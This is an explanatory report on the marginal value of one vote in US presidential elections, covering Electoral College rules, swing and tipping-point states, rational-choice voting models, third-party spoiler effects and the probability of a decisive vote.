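# Whether a single vote matters in safe and swing states

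## Marginal reasoning and the American way of electing a president

In a United States presidential election, the chance that one more ballot changes the winner depends heavily on where the voter lives. Either major candidate could win in a few states, but in most the result is hardly in doubt months before anyone votes. Since the 1950s, economists, political scientists and philosophers have argued about whether voting is worth the trouble for an individual, and whether someone in a state with a foregone result should back a major candidate, back a minor one or stay at home. Much of the argument rests on marginal reasoning, a habit of thought from economics, and on the unusual rules by which Americans choose a president.

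### Marginal and total value

Marginal reasoning means judging an option by the difference it makes, given everything else that will happen. A household that lives largely on bread would go hungry without it, so the loaves it eats in a year are worth a great deal. But if the household already has two fresh loaves, a third adds almost nothing, because it will go stale before anyone eats it. When deciding whether to buy the third loaf, the household should compare what that loaf adds with what it costs, rather than consider the total value of bread or the average value of a loaf. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Anthony Downs (1957) gave the general rule that an act is rational if "its marginal return is larger than its marginal cost".

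Votes have a total value and a marginal value. Americans cast 155,240,953 votes for president in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential battleground states, 2024*, and together those votes decided who would govern for four years. Removing any one of them would not have changed the winner. People who argue about voting often talk past each other because one side is thinking of the total value and the other of the marginal value.

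The comparison with bread fails in one respect, because an election has a threshold. Each extra loaf is worth a little less than the last, but an extra vote nearly always has no effect on who wins and very rarely decides the election. Before the count, the marginal value of a vote is therefore a small chance of a large effect.

Downs called the probability of casting the decisive vote "very small indeed", but added that it is not zero and can even be significant when a voter expects a very close result. A tiny probability multiplied by a very large benefit is not necessarily tiny, so some common claims that a single vote doesn't matter are too strong. For example, the economist David Henderson wrote on the economics website Econlib in 2020 that a vote for president "makes no difference on the margin", even in a closely fought state.

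Henderson's argument is stronger for campaigns, which deal in what he calls "much thicker margins". His example is Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes and so won the presidency. That April the Clinton administration had sent armed agents to take Elián González, a Cuban boy, from his relatives in Florida, and many Cuban American voters were furious. Gore, who was Clinton's vice president, criticised the raid for about one day. Henderson suggests that if Gore had continued for three days and moved 0.2 percent of Florida's Cuban vote, he would have become president. One reader objected that Cuban voters in Florida were reliably Republican anyway, but the example requires only a few hundred who were not. A candidate's decision can shift hundreds or thousands of votes, while a citizen controls only one, so a race can be well worth a campaign's effort even when each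 voter has very little influence on the result.

### The Electoral College

The 538 electors of the Electoral College choose the president, so the national popular vote does not decide the result. A candidate needs a majority of the electors, 270, to win. Each state has as many electors as it has senators and representatives, so California has 54 and Vermont has 3. The District of Columbia also has 3. If nobody reaches 270, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation.

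The Constitution lets each state legislature decide how to appoint its electors, as Electoral Vote Map's *What Is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact?* (2019, updated in 2026) explains. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia use a winner-take-all rule, which gives every elector to the candidate with the most votes in the state, however narrow the lead. Maine and Nebraska instead give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district.

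Under winner-take-all rules, the candidate who wins a state gets all its electors, whatever the margin. In Michigan in 2024, Republican Donald Trump beat Democrat Kamala Harris by 80,103 votes out of nearly 5.7 million and took all 15 electors. He would have won the same 15 with a lead of one vote or a million. In a lopsided state, therefore, one more vote only slightly widens or narrows a gap that nobody expects to close. The national vote total has no legal force either, and in 2000 and 2016 the candidate with the most votes nationwide lost the election.

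### Safe, swing and tipping-point states

A swing state is one that either major candidate has a realistic chance of carrying. A safe state is one that a major candidate is almost certain to carry. Most states are safe in most years. According to Ballotpedia, 38 states with 378 electoral votes had chosen the same party in four straight presidential elections before 2020. But a state can stop being safe, and two of the 38, Arizona and Georgia, switched parties that year.

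Forecasters use finer categories than safe and swing. They rate a race "safe" or "solid" if it is not competitive, "likely" if one party has a clear edge but an upset is possible, "lean" or "tilt" if the edge is small, and "toss-up" if neither party has an edge. Ballotpedia averaged the ratings of three forecasting groups and identified seven battleground states in 2024, the same seven that most commentators named. Trump won all of them. The table gives their electoral votes and the winner's lead, in percentage points, in the last two elections.

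| State | Electoral votes, 2024 | Lead in 2020 | Lead in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 11 | Biden 0.3 | Trump 5.5 |
| Georgia | 16 | Biden 0.2 | Trump 2.2 |
| Michigan | 15 | Biden 2.8 | Trump 1.4 |
| Nevada | 6 | Biden 2.4 | Trump 3.1 |
| North Carolina | 16 | Trump 1.3 | Trump 3.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 19 | Biden 1.2 | Trump 1.7 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | Biden 0.6 | Trump 0.9 |

These labels are forecasts, and voters have to act on them before knowing whether they were right. On the day before the 2024 election, one of the three groups, Sabato's Crystal Ball, moved Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin from toss-up to leaning Democratic. Trump won all four. A state rated "lean" is still competitive, so such misses are to be expected, but they show that the finer grades are a weak guide to who will win.

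A closer result does not by itself make a state more important. The tipping-point state is the one whose electoral votes make the winner's total reach or pass 270 when the winner's states are added up from the widest margin to the narrowest. Trump won 312 electoral votes in 2024. His three narrowest wins, starting with the closest, were Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and without them he had 268. Adding Pennsylvania took him past 270, so it was the tipping-point state. Wisconsin was closer, but Harris could have won both Wisconsin and Michigan and still have lost the presidency.

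The list of swing states for 2028 is already changing. A month before the midterm elections of November 2026, Political Wire's *A New Electoral Map for 2028* (2026) started from the same seven states. The Democrats then won the midterms by a wide margin, and the revised map of November 4, Electoral Vote Map's *2028 Presidential Election*, puts 222 electoral votes on the Democratic side, 219 on the Republican side and 97 in toss-up states. Its toss-ups are the same seven states plus New Hampshire. The map compares each state with the country as a whole, using the last two presidential elections and a smaller adjustment for the midterms. A state within 4 points of the national result is a toss-up, and one more than 14 points away is safe. This comparison suits a question about decisive votes because a state near the national average is likely to be close when the national contest is close.

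Other analysts expect more states to be competitive. Raw Story's *Guru's 2028 map shows GOP's only lifeline is hanging by a thread* (2026) describes several scenarios by the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris, which differ in how much of the Democrats' midterm gain lasts. If the Democrats keep half of their turnout advantage, they win 353 electoral votes, and Kansas, South Carolina and Alaska become competitive. In their worst scenario, they fall nine electoral votes short of a majority, and the election depends on Michigan, Arizona, Wisconsin, Nevada and North Carolina, with the first two decided by about a tenth of a point. Morris warns that forecasts made this early have a wide margin of error. Still, the two scenarios show why a swing state is not always a tipping-point state. Kansas might be very close in the first scenario, but with 353 electoral votes the Democrats would not need it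 to win.

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact could make the distinction between safe and swing states mostly obsolete. Its members agree to give all their electors to whichever candidate wins the most votes nationwide, starting once they together hold 270 electoral votes. Every ballot in the country would then count towards one national tally. By November 2026 eighteen states and the District of Columbia had joined, with 222 electoral votes. According to *The Electoral College could be irrelevant as soon as the 2028 election* (Rakich, 2026), the compact could apply in 2028 if Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin pass it and it survives constitutional challenges. Those five states have 61 electoral votes, which would bring the total to 283. Electoral Vote Map puts the deadline for the last state needed at early May 2028. All five are swing states, so their legislators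 would be giving up the extra weight that the present rules give their own constituents.

### The puzzle of turnout

Marginal reasoning runs into trouble as soon as anyone applies it to voting itself. Downs set out the starting point in a book published the same year as his article, *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Each citizen estimates the benefits, which Downs calls utility income, that he would receive over the next term under each of two parties, A and B, and subtracts one from the other:

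E(U<sub>A</sub>) − E(U<sub>B</sub>)

Here U<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>B</sub> are the benefits under the incumbent party A and the opposition party B, and E marks them as expectations. Downs calls the difference the expected party differential. If it is positive, the citizen votes for the incumbents. If it is negative, he votes for the opposition, and if it is zero, he abstains.

The puzzle appears when the citizen asks what he gains by casting the vote. He will live under the better party if it wins, whether or not he helped it, so the differential counts in favour of voting only to the extent that his ballot might decide the election. Downs argued in his article that, as long as each person "considers the behavior of others as given", studying the issues in order to vote correctly isn't worth even a little effort for most people, because the return is so small. This holds no matter how much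 they would lose under the wrong party.

The same arithmetic applies to the trip to the polling station, which also has a cost. Elizabeth Sanders, in *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, gives the standard version of Downs's calculation as R = PB − C, where R is the reward from voting, B is the benefit at stake, P is the probability that voting brings it about, and C is the cost. Because P is very small, R is negative for almost anyone who counts only personal gain. Goodin and Roberts (1975) conclude in *The Ethical Voter* that "No rational egoist should bother voting". Yet more than 155 million people voted in 2024, so either they were mistaken or the formula leaves something out.

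William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968), two political scientists, took the second view in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*. They thought it bizarre that a theory meant to explain political behaviour by rational choice should end by declaring the most basic political act irrational. Their remedy was one more term. A citizen votes if

pB + D > c

The letter p is how much one added vote raises the preferred candidate's chance of winning. It is about half the chance of a tie, because a tied contest already gives each side an even chance. B is the value of having the better of the two leading candidates win. The cost of voting, c, includes the time and trouble of casting a ballot and whatever else the voter could have done instead. D is the satisfaction the voter gets from voting itself, whoever wins, including the sense of having done one's duty.

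Without the new term, D, a citizen should vote only if B is greater than c divided by p, so B must be enormous when p is tiny. If D is larger than c, the citizen votes even when p is zero, so respectable turnout in the safest state needs no special explanation.

Critics objected that if any unexplained vote can be attributed to D, people are rational by definition and the theory rules nothing out. Ordeshook (2006) replied that the critics were inconsistent, since nobody calls it a tautology to say that people go into restaurants because they are hungry. The reply is partly fair, but hunger can be checked independently of going to restaurants, and D needs a similar check. Riker and Ordeshook attempted one with University of Michigan election surveys that asked people how close they expected the election to be, whether they cared about the outcome and how strongly they felt a citizen's duty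 to vote. They concluded that citizens behave as if they used the formula, though Ordeshook later conceded that the data were weak. The answers about closeness measure beliefs about the race, so they can show that people respond to competition, which Ordeshook says was the article's original aim, but not that p is large enough to make voting worth the trouble.

Of the four quantities, p differs most between states. A Californian and a Pennsylvanian with the same values have the same B, since they will get the same president, and filling in a ballot takes about as long in either place. Whether the two should act differently depends first on how large p is for each of them. It also depends on what B includes. Downs took a broader view of benefits than his reputation suggests. He allowed that "self-denying charity" can be a great source of benefit to the giver, so B may include what happens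 to other people. A vote may also have effects that the formula omits, such as sending a signal or helping a small party reach a legal threshold. This report uses s for everything a vote achieves besides changing the winner, including D.

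## The choices open to one voter and how each moves the count

Marginal reasoning compares one option with another, so a voter has to know the options before any formula can help. In 2024 a few libertarian economists who shared this method and much of their politics argued over what those options are.

### The libertarian dispute of 2024

On May 29, 2024, the Wall Street Journal published "Libertarians Should Vote for Trump" by the economist Walter Block, a supporter of the small-government Libertarian Party. Block's advice was only for Libertarians in states where he thought they could make the difference. In the passage that Morrissey quotes in *Fellow Libertarians, Vote Trump*, he names Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of that year's seven battlegrounds except North Carolina. In Arizona in 2020, the Libertarian nominee, Jo Jorgensen, received roughly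 50,000 votes, and Trump lost the state by about 10,000.

Block wanted libertarians everywhere else to vote for their own nominee, Chase Oliver. They were too few to carry Massachusetts or California for Trump, and he would win Tennessee and Idaho without them. A vote for Oliver in those states would make a statement and help keep the party on the ballot. MishTalk's *Should Libertarians Should Vote for Trump?* quotes more of the article, including Block's estimate that the party typically attracts 1 to 3 percent of the electorate. He was advising all those people at once, which is different from advising one of them.

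Some libertarians were scathing, and Garrison Center's *Don't Chip Off the Old Mr. Block* recommended that Block get his head examined. A week later, the economists David Henderson and Jon Murphy had a more useful disagreement on Econlib (2024). Murphy had written that if two options both take you away from where you want to go, picking the slower one "is not really any better". Henderson replied that it is better, and told Murphy to "think on the margin".

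Murphy and Henderson argued the point using American football, where a team tries to move the ball up the field to the end zone. Murphy said that a play that drops him back to the 40-yard line and one that drops him back to the 50 are both counterproductive. Henderson agreed, but pointed out that the 40 is closer to the end zone than the 50, and that economists often compare two bad alternatives and choose the less bad one.

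Henderson is right about outcomes. How far both candidates fall short of the ideal does not affect which one is better, or by how much. If a libertarian scores one candidate's presidency at minus 40 and the other's at minus 50, the stakes are 10, the same as if the scores were plus 50 and plus 40.

Murphy then clarified that Henderson's reasoning would be correct if a voter had only two options, but that there are others, including not voting. A reader objected that either Trump or Biden would be the next president whatever Murphy did, so his effective choice was between those two. Murphy replied that one of them would almost certainly win and his own vote would not affect which, so "there is no choice about who will be president". He said he could no more choose the president than the weather, but he could choose whether to vote and for whom.

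"I agree with this", Henderson replied, adding that Murphy therefore shouldn't have made the football comparison. Murphy accepted that it had confused his point. A coach who calls a play gets that play, but a voter who marks a ballot for Trump only adds one vote to Trump's total, and all the ballots together decide who becomes president. Henderson conceded little by agreeing, since he had taken the same view of a single vote in 2020 and still held to his ranking of bad outcomes.

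Murphy was right to include a third party and abstention in the comparison, but he overstated his case in saying that his vote would have no effect, because the chance of deciding the election is not zero. His preference for some third option over both major candidates also doesn't settle much. If that option is Oliver, he is ranking presidents again, and Oliver will not be president whichever ballot Murphy casts. A libertarian could consistently want Oliver in the White House and vote for Trump in Arizona, if the chance of deciding the election outweighed whatever else a vote for Oliver would achieve. Murphy looked beyond the major candidates so that he could at least say he had not chosen something he disliked. That can be a good reason, and it belongs to s, the other value of a vote.

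Libertarians spread themselves across the options. *Daniel Klein on the Lesser Evil* (Kinsella, 2024) gives the voting plans of 25 staff members at the libertarian magazine Reason: twelve for Oliver, six not voting, three for Kamala Harris (who had replaced Biden by then), two for other people, two undecided and none for Trump. Voters can also skip the presidential race and still vote on the other offices and propositions. In the comments under an earlier Henderson post on Econlib (2020), a Jorgensen voter from Arizona said he would have done this if she hadn't been on the ballot.

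### How one ballot moves the margin

Suppose 1,000 people have voted, 500 for Adams and 500 for Baker, and one voter remains. A third candidate, Clark, has no votes and can't win. If Adams and Baker tie, a coin toss decides the winner.

| The last voter's choice | Adams–Baker count | Adams's chance of winning | Baker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for Adams | 501–500 | 100% | 0% |
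| Votes for Baker | 500–501 | 0% | 100% |
| Votes for Clark | 500–500 | 50% | 50% |
| Abstains | 500–500 | 50% | 50% |

Voting for Clark and abstaining have the same effect on who wins. The only difference is that Clark gets one vote instead of none, which may matter for other reasons.

If the voter was going to choose Baker and chooses Adams instead, Adams goes from one vote behind to one vote ahead, so the margin moves by two and his chance of winning goes from 0 to 100 percent. If the voter was going to abstain or vote for Clark and chooses Adams instead, the margin moves by one and his chance rises by only 50 points. Switching between the major candidates has twice the effect because it takes a vote from one and adds it to the other.

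One voter can move the margin by the same one or two votes in any election, however lopsided. But if the count stood at 600 to 400 before the last voter arrived, Adams would win under all four choices. In a safe state, even the choice that moves the margin by two votes will almost never change the winner.

Campaign strategists use the same arithmetic when they decide whether to persuade opponents or turn out more of their own supporters. Political Wire's *The Simple Math of Voter Turnout* (2022) quotes the political analyst Ruy Teixeira reminding Democrats that persuading a Republican voter to switch nets them two votes, while turning out one more Democrat nets only one. Equis' *A change of minds* applies the rule to Latino voters in 2024. About 11 percent of Latinos who voted for Biden in 2020 told Equis pollsters they had switched to Trump, and each of them moved the margin twice as far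 as a Biden voter who stayed home.

Switching to the other major candidate moves the margin by two votes and dropping out moves it by one, so a group of switchers can matter as much as a group of dropouts twice its size. The COVID States Project's *Big shifts among less affluent Trump voters away from Republicans* reports a survey taken before the 2025 elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey. In households earning under $100,000, 10 percent of Trump's 2024 voters intended to vote for the Democrat and 34 percent for neither major candidate. Among Harris's voters in the same income group, 2 percent intended to vote for the Republican and 18 percent for neither.

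Among 100 Republican and 100 Democratic voters, the Democrats gain 10 switchers and lose 2, a net gain of 8 people that moves the margin by 16 votes. The Republicans lose 34 voters to abstention or third parties and the Democrats lose 18, so it takes a net loss of 16 people to move the margin by the same amount. These percentages are rough because the survey recorded intentions, and it overestimated the Democratic share by 6 points in Virginia and 2 in New Jersey.

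*On voting for third parties*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical voter who threatens to defect to a minor candidate unless his usual candidate changes her platform. A commenter asks whether he should threaten to vote for her main rival instead, since that would move the margin against her by two votes rather than one. But carrying out that threat would also be worse for the voter, because he would be helping the major candidate he likes less.

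### Votes "for the other side"

People who plan to vote for a third party often hear that this is a vote for the other side, or, in a milder version, that not voting is half a vote for the other side. Readers of MishTalk applied similar reasoning to Libertarians but disagreed about which side would benefit. One thought that Libertarians would either vote for Trump or stay home, and "Either way it's a vote for Trump." Another warned that a strong Libertarian candidate would only split the Republican vote and help the Democrats. A third expected Oliver, the Libertarian candidate, to take a couple of percent from Biden.

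These readers made different assumptions about what Libertarians would otherwise do. The next table shows how much each choice changes Adams's lead over Baker, depending on what the voter would have done instead.

| Would otherwise have | Votes for Adams | Votes for Baker | Votes for Clark or abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for Adams | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Voted for Baker | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Voted for Clark or abstained | +1 | −1 | 0 |

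In each row, a vote for Clark leaves Adams one vote better off against Baker than a vote for Baker would. Adams's supporters might tell all three kinds of voter that a vote for Clark is a vote for Baker, but this is literally false. In a looser sense, it is true for someone who would otherwise have voted for Adams, because choosing Clark cuts Adams's lead over Baker by one, as an extra vote for Baker would. If the person would have abstained, choosing Clark doesn't change the lead, and if they would have voted for Baker, it adds one to it.

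When a would-be Adams voter stays home, Adams's lead over Baker shrinks by one. A new vote for Baker would also shrink it by one, while a switch from Adams to Baker would shrink it by two. Staying home can therefore be called "a vote" for Baker when compared with a new Baker vote, or "half a vote" when compared with a switch. Baker's supporters can equally use either slogan when a would-be Baker voter stays home.

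A voter who prefers Adams to Baker but chooses Clark reduces Adams's lead by one vote, compared with voting for Adams. The political scientist Michael Munger, a former Libertarian candidate for governor of North Carolina, objects to this reasoning. In *Vote the LOTE?* (short for "the lesser of two evils"), he mocks the complaint that his party steals votes, because he thinks votes belong to voters and not to parties. He is right that neither major party has a claim on his ballot, but that does not change the effect on Adams's lead.

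For a voter who is still deciding, the slogans add only this one-vote difference. It is the same whatever she would otherwise have done, because she is comparing the votes she could cast. What she would otherwise have done matters when other people ask afterwards whether she, or a minor candidate, caused somebody to lose the election.

### What third-party voters and nonvoters would have done

The best-known case is Florida in 2000, where Ralph Nader, the Green Party's nominee, received 97,488 votes, about 180 times Bush's 537-vote lead over Gore. The Los Angeles Times article *Nader, Although Weaker, May Reprise His Spoiler Role* cites a national exit poll in which 47 percent of Nader's voters said that without him they would have chosen Gore, 21 percent Bush, and 30 percent nobody. If Florida's Nader voters matched that poll, Gore would have gained about 25,000 votes on Bush without Nader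 in the race.

Herron and Lewis (2007), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil Al Gore's Presidential Bid*, had better evidence, drawn from more than 46 million choices that Floridians had marked on about three million ballots. They found that at least 40 percent of Nader's Florida voters would have backed Bush if they had turned out without Nader in the race. They concluded that the other 60 percent did cost Gore the presidency, but only because Florida was extraordinarily close. If 30 percent would have stayed home, as in the exit poll, a 60–40 split of the rest would have given Gore a net gain of about 13,600 votes, roughly half the first estimate but still 25 times what he needed.

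So Nader's candidacy probably did elect Bush, even though the slogan was the reverse of the truth for a large minority of his voters. But no single Nader voter elected Bush, because if any one of them had voted for Gore instead, Bush would still have won by 536 votes.

Devine and Kopko (2021), in *Did Gary Johnson and Jill Stein Cost Hillary Clinton the Presidency*, estimated that most people who voted for Johnson, the Libertarian, or Stein, the Green, in 2016 would have abstained if neither had run. For those people, voting for a minor candidate took no vote from either major one. Devine and Kopko also estimated that most of Johnson's other voters would have supported Trump, and concluded that the two minor candidates had not cost Clinton an Electoral College majority.

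A few days after the 2020 election, Block suggested in the Wall Street Journal that Trump might have lost the presidency because of Jorgensen, whose total was larger than Biden's lead in several states. Henderson replied on Econlib that her votes could have mattered only in Arizona and Georgia, and that Block was implicitly assuming that nearly all of her voters would otherwise have chosen Trump. Henderson guessed that 20 percent of them would not have voted and that at most two thirds of the others would have chosen Trump. If the share was two thirds, then out of every 100 Jorgensen voters, about 53 would have chosen Trump, 27 would have chosen Biden and 20 would not have voted, for a net gain to Trump of about 27 votes.

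| State | Jorgensen's votes | Trump's net gain on Henderson's guess | Biden's lead when Henderson wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 50,121 | 13,366 | 15,432 |
| Georgia | 61,951 | 16,520 | 11,595 |

On these numbers, Trump would have won Georgia and narrowly lost Arizona. But the Arizona count was not finished, and Biden's final lead there was about 10,000 votes, the figure Block used in 2024. With Biden's lead at that size, Trump would have won both states under Henderson's guess, but Biden would still have won the presidency with 279 electoral votes. Henderson admitted that his percentages were a gut feeling, and the Arizona result depends on them. To win there, Trump needed a net gain of about 20 votes from every 100 Jorgensen voters. If half of them had abstained, he would have needed 70 percent of the rest.

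Fowler (2024) reported for the broadcaster NPR that less than 2 percent of voters in 2024 chose anyone other than Trump or Harris, and that Oliver received only about 640,000 votes. Munger had cited early polls in which third-party candidates took three times as many votes from Biden as from Trump. The pattern looked different after Harris had replaced Biden and the election was over. FairVote's *Most 2024 third-party voters support ranked choice voting* describes a November survey of 538 people who had voted for Stein, Oliver, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. or Cornel West. Most preferred Trump to Harris, and 13 percent would have stayed home. The sample is small, and FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, so it has an interest in showing that minor candidates affect results. Still, the survey does not support the claim that a typical third-party vote that year was a vote for Trump.

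The slogan about not voting needs the same check. About a million New Jersey citizens who voted in 2024 did not vote in the state's November 2025 election. According to an analysis from Michigan State University, their absence would not have affected the partisan balance if the mix of voters had stayed the same. But the mix changed, because voters registered with neither party, about 35 percent of the state's registered voters, turned out at lower rates than Democrats did.

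In *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025) asked eligible Americans who had not voted whom they would have chosen. These nonvoters favoured Biden by 46 to 35 percent in 2020 and Trump by 44 to 40 percent in 2024. People may lean towards the winner when asked after the election, and the national figures may not hold in a particular swing state. Taken at face value, they imply that the average nonvoter would have added about a tenth of a vote to Biden's margin in 2020 and about a twenty-fifth of a vote to Trump's in 2024.

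## What it takes for one vote to decide an election

The Adams and Baker example had 1,000 other voters, an even number, so one more vote could break a tie. An odd number of other voters can't tie, so a single vote for Adams matters only if he is exactly one vote behind. The table shows the counts closest to the threshold. It leaves out people who vote for minor candidates and assumes that a coin toss settles any tie.

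| Other voters, Adams–Baker | Adams's chance if the last voter abstains | Adams's chance if the last voter chooses him | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500–500 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 500–501 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 501–500 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 499–501 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A vote for Adams is pivotal if it breaks a tie or makes one. Breaking a tie turns an even chance into a win, and making one turns a loss into an even chance, so either raises Adams's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. In a large electorate the two situations are about equally likely, since a count of 500,000 to 500,000 is hardly more probable than 500,000 to 500,001. One added vote therefore raises Adams's chance of winning by an amount, p, that is about half the chance of a tie, t, whether the number of other voters is even or odd. If t is 1 in 10 million, p is about 1 in 20 million.

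A vote that makes or breaks a tie would be worth half an election on average even if ties weren't settled by a coin toss. If the law gave every tie to Baker, a vote for Adams would change the winner if it broke a tie but not if it made one. An Adams voter who didn't know whether the number of other voters was even or odd would still gain half an election on average.

Papers differ on this factor of two. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) halves the stakes for the reason just given. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) counts a vote in full if it breaks or makes a tie in a state whose electors would then decide the presidency, and halves it only where those electors would bring the Electoral College itself to a tie. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009)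 also counts a state tie in full. It puts the average American's chance of being decisive in 2008 at 1 in 60 million, which makes p about 1 in 120 million.

The full figure is correct for someone choosing between the two major candidates, because switching a vote from one to the other changes the margin by two. It is twice the correct figure for someone choosing between voting and staying home. The error is small compared with the differences between states, but it could change the decision of someone who finds voting barely worth the trouble.

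### Who is pivotal in a one-vote result

Suppose Adams beats Baker by 501 votes to 500. If any one of Adams's voters had stayed home, the result would have been a tie, so all 501 were pivotal. The order of voting does not affect the count, so the last of them to vote was no more decisive than the rest. None of Baker's 500 voters were pivotal, because Adams would still have won if any of them had stayed home.

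In the comments on a 2016 post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, one reader suggested that when an election is won by one vote, everybody is pivotal, including people who didn't vote. Another corrected this, noting that a nonvoter who preferred the loser could have made a tie, but a nonvoter who preferred the winner could not have changed the result. In an exact tie, every voter on both sides is pivotal.

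If Adams beats Baker by two votes, nobody is pivotal in this sense, because Adams would still have won by one if any one of his supporters had not voted. But if one of them had voted for Baker instead, the election would have been tied.

### Recounts and courts

Many people doubt that one vote can decide a large election, because the official count does not settle a very close result. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012) raises the possibility that "lawyers, judges, or bureaucrats" would end up deciding it. In an extreme example, the presidential election of 1876 depended on a margin of 889 votes in South Carolina, amid credible allegations of fraud, and party leaders settled it with an informal deal a few days before the inauguration. On this view, no single ballot ever turns a candidate's defeat into victory, because the result is disputed even when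 the margin is much larger than one vote.

Disputes over narrow results are far more likely than ties. Geruso and Spears (2020), in *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College*, used tens of thousands of simulated elections from each of three statistical models. Two were forecasts of the 2020 election, and the third drew on results from 1988 to 2016. For each simulated election, they calculated how many of the winner's votes officials would have to discard in a single state to reverse the national result.

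| Largest margin in the deciding state | Chance of a presidential election this close |
|---|---|
| 150 votes | 0.07% |
| 1,500 votes | 0.6–0.7% |
| 7,500 votes | about 3% |
| 15,000 votes | 5–6% |
| 150,000 votes | 18–23% |

These figures assume a turnout of 150 million, and only the historical model was precise enough to give the figure for a margin of 150 votes. Geruso and Spears did not try to predict which results courts would overturn, so the table shows how often judges or officials would have the opportunity to overturn one. A margin of 7,500 votes or fewer, in either direction, covers about 15,000 possible results, only one of which is an exact tie. If they are all about equally likely, each has a chance of roughly 1 in 500,000.

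An earlier version of *How Likely Is It that Courts Will Select the US President?* criticizes research on decisive votes for ignoring the lesson of the 2000 election, when a narrow result led to litigation. Gelman had already answered this objection in 2016, when his readers raised it. He told them that one vote can trigger a recount or lawsuit, and can also help a candidate win a recount or avoid one.

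Suppose there are a million other voters, and each possible lead close to zero has a chance of 1 in 100,000. Because the number of other voters is even, Adams's lead among them can only be an even number, such as −2, 0 or 2. If the count is perfect, an extra vote for Adams matters only when his lead is zero, and then it raises his chance of winning by 50 percentage points.

Now suppose that every result within 100 votes goes to court. Adams has no chance of winning if he is 100 votes behind, an even chance if the candidates are tied, and a certain win if he is 100 ahead. Each vote between those points adds half a percentage point to his chance. An extra vote therefore changes his chance only slightly, but it does so at 200 different margins, from 100 votes behind to 99 ahead.

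| | Perfect count | Disputed count |
|---|---|---|
| Leads at which an extra vote helps Adams | 1 | 100 |
| Gain in his chance at each of them | 50 points | 0.5 points |
| Chance of each lead | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Overall gain from the extra vote | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The totals match because Adams's chance of winning must rise from 0 to 100 percent between a clear defeat and a clear victory. A dispute spreads that rise over more votes but doesn't make it smaller.

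For the same reason, one vote can matter even if the court is unfair. If the judges favour Baker, Adams may need a lead of 60 votes to have an even chance, so his chance of winning climbs at a slightly larger lead. One vote can matter even if party leaders make a backroom deal to ignore the count and toss a coin whenever the margin is under 100. A vote makes no difference well inside that range, but at either edge it can move Adams into or out of the coin toss.

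A single vote can affect the outcome of a disputed election because candidates are slightly less likely to sue, and slightly less likely to win, as the margin against them grows. One of Gelman's readers still found it hard to believe that one more vote in the margin could keep a case out of court. Some states do order recounts at a fixed margin, but the argument doesn't depend on such a cutoff.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that officials will respect a large enough margin. If they would install Baker whatever the count, no vote for Adams could change the outcome. The second is that leads within the disputed range are about equally likely, which is reasonable if forecast errors are much larger than the range. For example, if candidates dispute results within half a percentage point and forecasts are often wrong by two points, nobody can say beforehand that one part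 of the disputed range is much likelier than another.

### Cheating and miscounting

Another of Gelman's readers thought that cheating would invalidate the argument, because cheats do not move results at random. He imagined an election with 100 million voters and a forecast typically off by one percentage point. Cheats who could shift about 5,000 votes would push a close result away from a tie, which he supposed might make near-ties a thousand times rarer.

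Gelman replied that a 1 in 1,000 chance of such interference would barely change a voter's 1 in a million chance of being decisive. Even if interference is more common in close races, he thought the voter's chance of being decisive might fall by a tenth. His argument depends on cheating being rare, which the reader doubted.

A stronger reply is that one vote can still decide the election even with cheating. Suppose Baker's side can see the count and add as many false votes as it needs, up to 5,000. Near-ties will disappear from the official results, as the reader predicted. But Adams still wins if his honest lead is more than 5,000, so one honest vote can decide the election by taking his lead past 5,000 instead of past zero. In an electorate of 100 million, an error of one percentage point in his predicted share changes his lead by two million votes, so an honest lead of 5,000 is about as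 likely as a tie. One vote is therefore about as likely to decide the election as before. It would be worthless only if the cheats could overturn almost any likely margin.

Honest mistakes reduce a voter's chance of deciding the election by less. Random counting errors, like recounts, make the exact number of votes needed to win uncertain. A rejected ballot has no influence, and rejections are not rare. Florida rejected 21,973 absentee ballots in the 2016 general election, according to the earlier version of Geruso and Spears's paper. But if officials reject one ballot in 100, a voter's chance of deciding the election falls by only 1 percent.

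Gelman conceded that estimates of around 1 in a billion for the safest states are speculative and depend on the model, but he called those near 1 in a million "pretty solid". An improbable disruption that the model leaves out hardly affects the 1 in a million estimates, but it could easily be more likely than a decisive vote in Oklahoma.

### Elections that one vote decided

*The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) is the best systematic count of pivotal votes. Mulligan and Hunter looked for votes cast for a candidate who tied or won by one vote, which matches the definition used here. They found one such vote in every 89,000 cast in elections to the US Congress, and one in every 15,000 in elections to state legislatures.

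These are averages over all votes, and small elections produce one-vote margins more often than large ones. The congressional figure is also uncertain because it rests on a single race, in Buffalo in 1910. Mulligan and Hunter also found that recounts and other procedures that depend on the margin affect how often the final result shows a one-vote margin, so official results are an imperfect guide to how often one vote would have mattered.

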